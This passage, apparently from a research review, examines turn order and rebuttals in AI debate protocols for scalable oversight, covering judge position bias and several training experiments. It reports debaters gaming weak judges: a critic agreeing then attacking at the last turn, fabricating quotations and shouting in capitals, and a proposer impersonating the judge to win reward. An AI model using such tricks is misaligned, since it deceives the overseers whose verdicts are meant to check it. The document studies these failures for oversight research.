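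Courtroom experiments have also tended to find a recency effect. In *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli found that mock jurors favoured the side that presented its case second. Costabile and Klein, in *Finishing Strong* (2005), found that incriminating evidence was more likely to lead to a guilty verdict when it came late in the trial, and linked this to what jurors remembered.

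Such experiments use materials fixed beforehand, so neither side can revise its case after hearing the other's. They therefore separate the effect of presentation order from differences in what the speakers know, which AI debate experiments have rarely done. But the participants were people following trials, and the results may not apply to a language model that has the whole transcript in its context and doesn't forget the opening speech over a week.

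### Groups that vote instead of judging

Speaking first seems to help when the debaters settle the question themselves. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The three answered multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues tested ten pairs of models on four question sets and looked at cases where the stronger and weaker models had disagreed when working alone and the group then adopted one of their answers. In these cases, the group adopted the stronger model's answer 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Accuracy on all questions changed much less, from 69% to 66%. Later speakers read the first answer before writing their own, so an early answer can shape everything that follows. The order in which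 agents read views that are already written may have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues rearranged views that agents had written independently, and the views placed later had more influence. A group member may therefore benefit from speaking first and also from having its view placed last in what the others read.

### What counterbalancing can and cannot fix

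A position effect can distort reported accuracy unless the experimenter balances the order. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Khan and colleagues always listed the correct answer first when they used only one order. If a judge were right 63% of the time with the correct answer first and 41% with it second, that practice would give a reported accuracy of 63%, while a balanced order would give 52%.

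Tossing a coin for the speaking order prevents this distortion over many questions. With only four questions, it is safer to run each one in both orders. Neither method reduces the judge's bias, so the first speaker in the same example would still win 61% of the debates.

Position effects can also lower average accuracy, even when each side goes first equally often. Suppose the arguments justify odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, for the correct side. A judge who triples the odds of whichever side she reads first gives the correct side 12 to 1, or 92%, when it comes first and 4 to 3, or 57%, when it comes last. These average to 75%, below the justified 80%. The bias lowers her confidence in the correct side by 23 points when it comes last but raises it by only 12 when it comes first, because a judge who is already fairly confident has little room to become more so.

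Having the judge read each debate in both orders makes individual verdicts more reliable. In this example, the experimenter can multiply the two odds, 12 and 4/3, and take the square root, which recovers the unbiased odds of 4 to 1. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 75%, which is less accurate but still better than relying on one reading in a randomly chosen order. The square-root correction is exact only if the bias always multiplies the odds by the same factor, which may not be true of real judges. If the verdict changes between the two readings, the experimenter also learns that the judge wasn't sure.

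Judging each debate in both orders doubles the amount of judging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that this didn't change accuracy significantly and reduced the variance only slightly, so it recommended randomising the order instead. That makes sense for estimating a judge's average accuracy. In training, however, each verdict becomes a reward, and the debater in the example would receive 0.92 or 0.57 for the same speech depending on the order it was randomly assigned. Those differences average out over many debates, but they make each reward less informative.

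In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rank a debate's arguments by strength from a numbered list. They compared the results with a ranking calculated from which arguments attacked or supported which others. The models' rankings showed biases related to an argument's position and length, though better prompting may reduce the position bias.

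With a plain instruction, the correlation with the calculated ranking was only 0.11 on one set of debates. Adding three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46, and Sanayei and colleagues report that such prompting also reduced the biases. But ranking many arguments is a different task from choosing a winner. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that asking judges to reason step by step either lowered their accuracy or didn't change it significantly.

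None of these measures removes the second speaker's extra information, and running a second debate in the opposite order only lets each side have it once. In the lease debate, each side would win once, resulting in a tie on a question that has a clear answer in the lease.

A proposer and a critic can't swap turns, but an experimenter can print the critique above the proposer's answer for half the judges, with both texts labelled to show which was written first. This would show how much of the critic's success comes from being last on the page, but it wouldn't remove any advantage the critic gains from having the last reply.

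## What rebuttals add to a verdict

A rebuttal can bring in evidence that the judge lacked, as Ana's does in the lease debate. But it can also repeat an earlier point, or give the wrong side another chance to persuade the judge. The simplest way to find out which effect is larger is to run each debate once, with models not trained to debate, and compare the verdicts with and without the later speeches.

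### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts to which the judge has little or no access. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found first that single-turn debates didn't help people answer the hard questions, and later that two-turn debates didn't either. Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy and let the judge decide when to stop. That rule makes it hard to tell how much each extra round helped. Judges presumably ask for more rounds when a question is hard, so the longest debates could have the least accurate verdicts even if every round helped.

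Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length of their main debates at three simultaneous rounds. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations, which a program checked against the text. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters, and each speech chosen as the most persuasive of 16 drafts, judges were right this often:

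| | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These figures show that three rounds of debate were much better than none, but not how much of the gain came after the openings. Khan and colleagues capped the transcript at 900 words, or 150 words per speech. Under the same cap, a one-round debate would give each side 450 words for its opening. An experimenter who varies the number of rounds must therefore hold constant either the length of each speech or the length of the whole debate, and these could give different answers.

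Debaters who have read a text hidden from the judge can quote a new passage in every round. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that part of the gain came from supplying evidence rather than checking arguments. Their own experiments cover the harder case where the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer but may not be able to tell whether the answer is right.

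### Taking the rebuttals away

In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer writes an answer and the critic writes an opening that agrees or disagrees with it and gives reasons. Two rounds of simultaneous speeches follow, and the judge then decides whether the answer is correct. To measure what those rounds add, the researchers also had judges decide after reading only the answer and the critic's opening.

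They used 976 programming problems, where an answer is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where it must match a hidden grid of coloured cells exactly. Most of the answers were correct, so a judge who approved everything would look quite accurate. To avoid rewarding that, they scored judges by macro-F1. For each class of answer, correct or incorrect, the F1 score is

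$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of answers the judge rightly puts in the class, $FP$ the number she wrongly puts there and $FN$ the number she wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. If 74% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 74% accurate but scores 0.85 for one class and 0 for the other, so her macro-F1 is only 0.43.

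The table shows the results on the programming problems with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as both debaters and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as the judge.

| Pattern | What the judge reads | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The answer | 0.66 |
| AAA | The answer and two speeches defending it (consultancy) | 0.69 |
| AB | The answer and the critic's opening | 0.85 |
| AB(AB)(AB) | The answer, the critic's opening and two more rounds | 0.83 |

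Nearly all of the improvement comes with the critic's opening. On the logic puzzles, debate also beat consultancy by 14 points (hundredths of macro-F1) when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, and by 16 when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings, which worked on programming problems.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later rounds in 94% to 99% of cases. The next table counts the verdicts that changed. Its last two columns are calculated from the number of changes and the change in each judge's error rate.

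| Debater and judge | Debates compared | Verdicts changed | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 119 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 988 | 132 | 67 | 65 |

(Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can give different verdicts on the same transcript.)

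For the larger Qwen pairing, the 95% interval for the change in error rate runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.0, so rebuttals can't have helped much. There were too few logic puzzles to rule out an effect of several points for Opus.

With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and only 28 approvals into rejections. The share of all debates in which this judge accepted a wrong answer rose from 11% to 15%, while the share in which it rejected a right one fell from 11% to 7.5%. Its overall error rate hardly changed, but more of its errors were acceptances of wrong answers, which do more harm in training than rejections of right ones.

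Rebuttals also cost money. With the proposer's answers already generated, a full debate cost about twice as much per task as stopping after the critic's opening for Opus, nearly three times as much for the larger Qwen pairing and almost four times as much for Gemini. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest stopping after one critique when labelling a single answer. They don't suggest this for training, where a speech that doesn't change the verdict might still be useful.

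### Why a good reply can still lower accuracy

A rebuttal acts on a judge who already has an opinion. Let $a$ be her accuracy before she reads it, $c$ the share of her wrong verdicts that it corrects, and $s$ the share of her right verdicts that it spoils. Her accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,s.$$

Rebuttals make a judge more accurate only if $c/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy before the rebuttals, $c$ is the chance that they correct a wrong verdict, and $s$ is the chance that they overturn a right one. If the judge is right half the time, $c$ only has to be greater than $s$. If the judge is right 90% of the time, $c$ has to be more than nine times $s$.

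Before the rebuttals, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing was right in about 89% of debates. The rebuttals corrected 14 of its 110 wrong verdicts (13%) and spoiled 22 of its 866 right ones (2.5%), a net loss of eight right verdicts. They were five times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, but because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by about eight to one, they had to be eight times as likely to do so to keep accuracy from falling. A strong opening critique therefore leaves later speeches little room to improve the verdicts, and the same rebuttals could help more when the judge is less accurate after the openings.

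### When nobody disagrees

The critics agreed with the proposer in 68% to 82% of debates, which left nothing to rebut. The overall figures of 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged therefore understate the effect of replies when the two sides disagree. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic disagreed in about 222 of 976 debates. Even if all 36 changed verdicts came from those 222 debates, the later rounds left 84% of the contested verdicts unchanged. The same calculation gives at least 97% for Gemini and at least 72% for Opus, though Opus had only 25 contested debates.

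Agreement may also explain why two more rounds did not correct the judges' remaining mistakes. The Gemini critic endorsed a wrong answer in 8.3% of debates, and the judge accepted a wrong answer after the full debate in 8.3%. The two rates were 20% and 18.5% for Opus, and 7.2% and 8.7% for the larger Qwen pairing. If these are largely the same debates, as the similar rates suggest, most of the errors occur where the critic, in its opening, missed the flaw. The rules forbid debaters to change sides, so neither has a reason to point out the flaw later.

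The result is therefore weaker evidence about protocols that require the critic to oppose the answer, such as the one Kenton and colleagues use. When the proposer's answer is correct in such a protocol, the critic's objection is always mistaken. A rebuttal might matter more there, because only the proposer can clear up the mistake. The experiments also don't test ABA, in which the proposer answers the critique once and the debate ends, because Elasky and colleagues removed both later rounds together, including the critic's replies.

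### What happens in the transcripts

Some rebuttals did expose errors. In one programming debate, the critic rejected a correct program after working through it by hand and leaving out a step that lowers a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty calculation. In one of the logic puzzles, the critic rejected a correct grid because it had misread a 6 as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic kept to its reading. A judge can settle either dispute by checking the program or the grid, but learns nothing from the repetition by only comparing how sure the two sides sound.

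A rebuttal can also bring in decisive new evidence and still fail. In another debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named that input in its final speech, though it got the program's output wrong. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then drew up a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0 that the program didn't contain. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, and answered a different objection that the critic had made earlier.

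Extra speeches from one side have a more predictable effect. When the proposer defended its answer on the logic puzzles with no critic present, judges became more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Opus 4.5 rejected a correct answer in 2.5% of all cases, down from 21%, but accepted a wrong one in 28%, up from 16%. For Gemini 3 Flash, wrong rejections fell from 11% to 1% and wrong acceptances rose from 13% to 18%. A longer defence helped the judge follow correct solutions, but it also made wrong ones more convincing.

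### When the critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between their pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when reading the answer alone, and the judge must treat the critic's claims as things to check.

In one case where debate worked, the task was to build a tree of $n$ nodes whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program used $n$ as the minimum total, but the correct minimum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When a critic named the correct minimum, the judge recalculated it, built a small test case that neither debater had mentioned, and rejected the program.

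Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and recorded whether each judge had checked anything itself. In the three successful pairings, judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% of cases when it read only the answer, and in 16% when it also read the critic's opening. It seems to have treated the critique as a substitute for its own checking. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%.

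Adding the rebuttals brought those two rates back up to 31% and 53%. Rebuttals may prompt a weak judge to check for itself, perhaps because the two sides now dispute something specific. But the extra checking didn't produce significantly better verdicts, so these judges may have been checking badly.

Debate didn't help in two of the five pairings, even though the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five. In those two, the critic had no useful lead over the judge. Its macro-F1 was slightly below the judge's in the gpt-oss pairing and less than one point above it in the smaller Qwen pairing.

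Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models. A single model reviewer labeled who checked what, and no person has yet verified its labels.

A follow-up on the larger Qwen pairing supports the first condition more directly. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. The new judge scored 0.80 when it saw only the answer, compared with 0.66 for the original judge. Adding the critic's opening brought both judges to 0.85, a gain of less than 5 points for the new judge and 18 for the original.

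They also tried a shorter prompt for the judge. The original instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and run its own trace, and in some debates the judge had invented bugs in correct programs that both debaters had approved. With the shorter prompt, the smaller judge's score on the answer alone rose from 0.66 to 0.75, and the lead of full debate over consultancy halved to 7 points. The benefit of debate therefore depends heavily on how well the judge does without it. Rebuttals did not raise the score in any of the four combinations of judge and prompt.

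### People and models after three rounds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reports a more favourable result for longer debates, at least when people are the judges. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three rounds, speaking simultaneously in each, with at most 100 words per speech.

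Before reading a debate, 92 people chose which statement they believed, and they chose again afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 changed to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who started out right changed to the wrong one. In a separate group of 80 who instead questioned a single consultant arguing one side, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

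The gain from debate is statistically significant, but people were still wrong 42% of the time after three rounds. With 92 participants, the margin of error on that figure is about ten points, so their accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other proprietary models changed little. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%, largely because it favoured whichever argument it read first. The claim in the title therefore fits most of these models, but not GPT-5.2.

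Much of the gap between people and models may come from where they started. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at the same rate as the human readers, about one time in ten. It corrected 18% of its wrong answers, compared with 35% for people, so people did get more out of the debates. But a judge who began at 85% accuracy and then switched at exactly the human rates would end at about 81%. On these rates, then, the debates would have made even people less accurate if they had known as much as the model did at the start. (People who know a subject well may also be harder to talk out of a right answer, in which case the loss would be smaller.)

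The experimenters tried to remove this difference by instructing models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Among people who really held such a belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%. Among the instructed models, accuracy rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 18% to 27% for GPT-4o, but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters had told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but to give it up if the debate offered strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the instruction to play a part, so the comparison with sincerely mistaken people is loose.

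None of this shows what the rebuttals contributed, because the experimenters recorded judgments only before the debate and after all three rounds, and had no group that read only the openings. The 19 people who corrected themselves may have done so when they read the first speech for the right answer, or only after they saw the other side fail to answer it.

Randomly assigning readers to one, two or three rounds would settle this. Asking the same reader for a verdict after every round would need fewer people, but according to Hogarth and Einhorn, people who answer step by step give more weight to what they read last. The debaters would also need to know in advance how many rounds they had, because a three-round debate cut short after its openings would probably look worse than a debate planned for one round.

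## What turn order teaches debaters in training

A turn order that is harmless in single debates can still fail in training, because training makes whatever wins more common. Suppose one in a hundred of a critic's closing speeches contains a misleading trick that always convinces the judge. An experimenter who ran a few hundred debates would hardly notice. Now suppose the critic writes eight closing speeches for each debate, the judge picks the most convincing one, and the critic is trained to imitate the speeches picked. At least one of the eight contains the trick in $1 - 0.99^8$ of debates, or about 8%, so after this round the critic uses it about 8% of the time. A second round raises this to 47%, and a third to over 99%.

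Real training is slower and messier, but it changes debaters' behavior in the same direction. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdict in one-off debates, so a designer can't use that result to predict what rebuttals will look like after thousands of rewarded attempts. Training can also have a good effect, because if wrong answers keep losing to sound critiques, the proposer learns to give fewer wrong answers.

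Earlier training experiments provide little evidence about turn order. For its first results, NYU's Alignment Research Group had each debater write one speech defending an assigned answer, at the same time as its opponent. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, but the same happened in comparison protocols where the models had learned to argue without an opponent. The group's later paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found this improvement with trained debaters but not with trained consultants. Three studies from 2026 let the proposer choose its own answer and vary the number of turns that follow.

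### A critic that agrees and then attacks

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to play both roles on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. They compared four kinds of training: A, AB, ABAB, and a version of A that replaced the judge with a comparison to the known answer. They expected A to do worst and training on the known answers to do best.

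The proposer's accuracy on questions not used in training rose in all four setups, and both debate formats finished between the setup expected to do worst and the one expected to do best. When the experimenters used the larger Qwen model as the judge instead, the four setups had indistinguishable results. That judge could already classify answers almost perfectly when training began, so a critic could add little.

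In the ABAB run with the small judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. With the larger judge, the share also fell in ABAB, but more slowly and by less. The critic had learned to condemn every answer in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake.

In ABAB the critic also learned to agree in its first speech that the answer looked correct, then declare it wrong in its final speech. Nobody had told it to do this, and the debaters' prompts even included a note about seeking the truth.

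The strategy makes sense given the turn order. The proposer's only chance to answer the critic comes between the critic's two speeches. If the critic attacks at once, the proposer can respond with a refutation that may weaken the attack when the critic repeats it. By agreeing first, the critic leaves the proposer with nothing to answer and can attack once the proposer has no turns left. In the lease debate, Ben would begin by accepting that clause 14 lets the tenant leave. Ana would then have no reason to bring up the amendment, and Ben could close with clause 31. The two extra turns would add nothing of substance, and the debate would effectively be AB again.

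This only works if the judge overlooks that the critic contradicted its own earlier speech. A careful judge would find the sudden reversal suspicious, but the tone seems to have swayed the small Llama judge.

### How the answers can improve while the verdicts get worse

The proposer kept improving even though the judge increasingly rejected correct answers, probably because of how training uses the reward. For each question, the experimenters ran eight debates and compared the proposer's reward in each with the average of the eight. A critic that makes the judge harsher on every answer also lowers that average, so the comparison barely changes. The proposer learns from the difference between the reward for a correct answer and the reward for a wrong one.

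The invented figures below show how this difference can persist even if the verdicts collapse. They are based on 80% of the proposer's answers being correct at both points.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct answer | 90% | 40% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 40% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 51% |
| Average extra reward for being correct | 0.50 | 0.35 |

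By the end, the verdicts are barely better than chance, but a correct answer still earns 0.35 more than a wrong one. If the critic continued until the judge rejected every answer, that difference would disappear and the proposer would stop learning.

How much it matters that the share of correct verdicts is falling therefore depends on what the debate is for. The experimenters point out that a developer who only wants better first answers, and never shows users the rest of the debate, might tolerate a dishonest critic. A developer who relies on the verdicts could not tolerate one. Doing so also seems risky when the same model is trained in both roles, because it learns to make false accusations as it learns to give better answers.

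The experiment is too small to settle much. The published comparison comes from a single random seed, or one set of the random choices made in training, although the experimenters say their other runs were consistent with it. They also worked harder on the prompts for debate than for the single proposer, which favours debate. They didn't test a critic that stays fixed while the proposer trains, so the results don't show whether training the critic helped or only taught it to cheat.

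### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment looked at that last question without training any models. For each question, its main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. In the resulting tree, every path from a solution to a rebuttal is a complete debate. Each path's score was the probability that a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

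Since every speech in the pool already has a score, the group could calculate the result of best-of-n selection instead of sampling again. If a pool contains $N$ speeches, ranked from worst (1) to best ($N$) for the debater who wrote them, and the $n$ draws can repeat, the chance of keeping the speech ranked $k$ is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

A larger $n$ puts more weight on the top of the ranking, much as longer training would. The group could set $n$ separately for each role, so it could optimise the proposer, the critic or both.

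The calculation works backwards from the end of the debate, like the nested "max" and "min" of the AB game. Suppose the pool has two solutions, one wrong and one right. Without a critic, the judge gives the wrong one 0.80 and the right one 0.70, because the wrong one is more confidently written. Each solution has three critiques. Those of the wrong solution lower its score to 0.70, 0.60 or 0.10, and the 0.10 comes from a critique that finds the mistake. Those of the right solution lower its score to 0.60, 0.55 or 0.45.

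A critic that picks one of the three critiques at random leaves the wrong solution with an average score of 0.47 and the right one with 0.53. A best-of-2 critic picks the most damaging critique with probability 5/9, the next with 3/9 and the weakest with 1/9, which lowers the averages to 0.33 for the wrong solution and 0.50 for the right one. The proposer then uses these averages to make its own best-of-2 choice between the solutions, and keeps the higher-scoring one three times in four.

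| | Score of wrong solution | Score of right solution | Chance that the proposer keeps the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.80 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Critic picks at random | 0.47 | 0.53 | 75% |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.33 | 0.50 | 75% |

Adding the critic reverses the ranking of the two solutions, so stronger selection now favours the right one. Optimising the critic widens the gap between their scores but doesn't change the ranking, so the proposer gains nothing more. A rebuttal adds a step at the start of the calculation, in which the proposer picks the reply to each critique that best restores the score.

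Arcadia Alignment ran this on 28 questions from three sets: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical statements to prove in Lean). It picked questions that Sonnet got right between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

Optimising the proposer against the judge alone gave mixed results. On the grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer won more often but was right less often, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic on those problems made the proposer win less often but give correct answers more often. Adding a critic also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs.

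A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the grid puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate by more than in the other two sets, apparently because it persuaded the judge to accept broken proofs. This is plausible because the judge could not run Lean and had to predict whether it would accept a proof, and a confident defence of a particular step is hard to check by eye.

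Extra turns also add text, which might help by itself. To test this, the group let the proposer use as much text for thinking as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

Once a critic was present, selecting its best critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three sets, and neither did selecting the best rebuttals. This suggests that an ordinary model instructed to criticise would do as well, which casts some doubt on the idea of debate as a game between two improving players.

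Some questions didn't fit the pattern. One of the wrong programs used a formula for the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 for this case and concluded that the program had been right by accident, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4 and called the case a counterexample, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The true value is 5, so the case was a real counterexample, but the stronger critique had miscalculated it and the judge missed the error. On another problem, no critique found a working counterexample, and choosing the most persuasive critique made the proposer less accurate.

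Arcadia Alignment calls its result on critics inconclusive. Heavier selection bases the estimate on fewer critiques, so the noise grows along with any effect. Optimising the critic seemed to help slightly on the programming problems with rebuttals, but the margin of error was too wide to tell. The questions may also have been too easy for a better critic to matter. According to a follow-up comment under the results, averaging the judge's score over many critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one helped very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

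In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary training runs that debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training against the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-10 applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run, and a fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer has learned what the critic tends to miss. Best-of-n also treats each question separately, so it can't show a debater learning one trick that works on every question.

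### One more turn for the proposer

Kenton and colleagues trained a debater of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, can solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

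$$\text{MCC} = (a_c - a_w)\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

Here the judge accepts a share $a_c$ of correct answers, $a_w$ of wrong answers and $q$ of all answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are correct. In the invented example above, the MCC falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC.

Kenton and colleagues report that when the proposer trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The proposer learned to add commentary in which it posed as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. In one wrong solution it wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although that format had no participant called Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

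With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks on questions kept out of training were:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 72.6% |
| AB | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the true answers | 77.3% |

AB therefore closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. That percentage is uncertain because the last row comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the percentage would be 37% or 57%. The AB result pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, and the A result pools three. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

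They then tested whether a rebuttal helps. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA had no advantage over AB, which they attribute to the judge already doing well. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. With this judge, ABA kept the judge's MCC most stable, followed by AB and then A, and the proposer's accuracy ranked in the same order. ABA with the weakened judge came close to the accuracy of AB with the standard judge.

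ABA had this advantage despite less training on the proposer's solution, which is the part that matters. For each training problem, Kenton and colleagues update the model on only one randomly chosen turn of the debate. About half the updates in AB go to solutions, compared with only a third in ABA. ABA's advantage might therefore have been larger with equal training on solutions.

The speeches themselves were less encouraging. Under AB with the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and put its claims in bold and capitals. The judge was easily swayed. Under ABA the critic behaved similarly, and the proposer replied with bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge went back to examining the mathematics, possibly because two emphatic speeches cancel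 each other out and leave a specific disagreement to look into. Kenton and colleagues tentatively count the result in favour of extra turns, but admit that they had hoped for better behaviour from both debaters.

### Word limits

All of the AB results required a limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long speeches, and they now think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

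One solution was to limit the length of critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew the further a turn ran over the limit. Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed about the same.

Having the last word may have contributed to the problem. The proposer's solution had no word limit either, so the proposer could have written at length, but it couldn't reply. The published runs can't separate the effect of the last word from that of unlimited length, because nobody has reported training ABA without a word limit.

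Word limits could also explain part of the contrast with the MATH experiment, where each speech could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words. Another explanation, from Kenton and colleagues, is that the debaters there could already solve most of the problems. If nearly every answer is right, a critic can earn reward almost only by attacking right answers, so it will practise spurious attacks. The judges and turn patterns also differed, so we can't tell from the two experiments which difference mattered.

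A word limit also restricts honest critics, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Explaining a subtle error in 100 words may be impossible, while asserting that an error exists takes only a few. A designer who tightens the limit to stop padding may therefore end up favouring bluffs.

Instructions affected the critic's behavior much less than the limits did. One version of the prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. This critic often conceded early in training, but it received more reward for objecting. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic told only to argue against the solution.

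A critic that learns to recognise errors may not learn to explain them. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and used the true answers to reward the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change for the critic to learn from them.

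### Longer debates or a different last word

In these studies, the number of turns also determines who speaks last, so the results don't establish that one extra turn helps and two extra turns hurt. When the proposer opens and the debaters alternate, the proposer speaks last if the number of turns is odd and the critic does if it is even. ABA therefore adds one turn to AB and gives the proposer the last word, while ABAB adds two and leaves the last word with the critic. Comparing AB with ABA can't show whether the rebuttal helped because it gave the judge more information or because the critic couldn't reply to it.

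An experiment that trained AB, ABA and ABAB under the same conditions could separate the two. Let $y$ be the judge's MCC at the end of training. Suppose that each extra turn adds $\beta$ to it, and that giving the proposer the last word adds $\gamma$. Then

$$\beta = \frac{y_{ABAB} - y_{AB}}{2}, \qquad \gamma = y_{ABA} - \frac{y_{AB} + y_{ABAB}}{2}.$$

If AB ended at 0.40, ABA at 0.52 and ABAB at 0.44, each added turn would add 0.02 and having A speak last would add 0.10, so most of ABA's gain over AB would come from who speaks last. If ABAB ended at 0.64 instead, each added turn would add 0.12 and having A speak last would add nothing.

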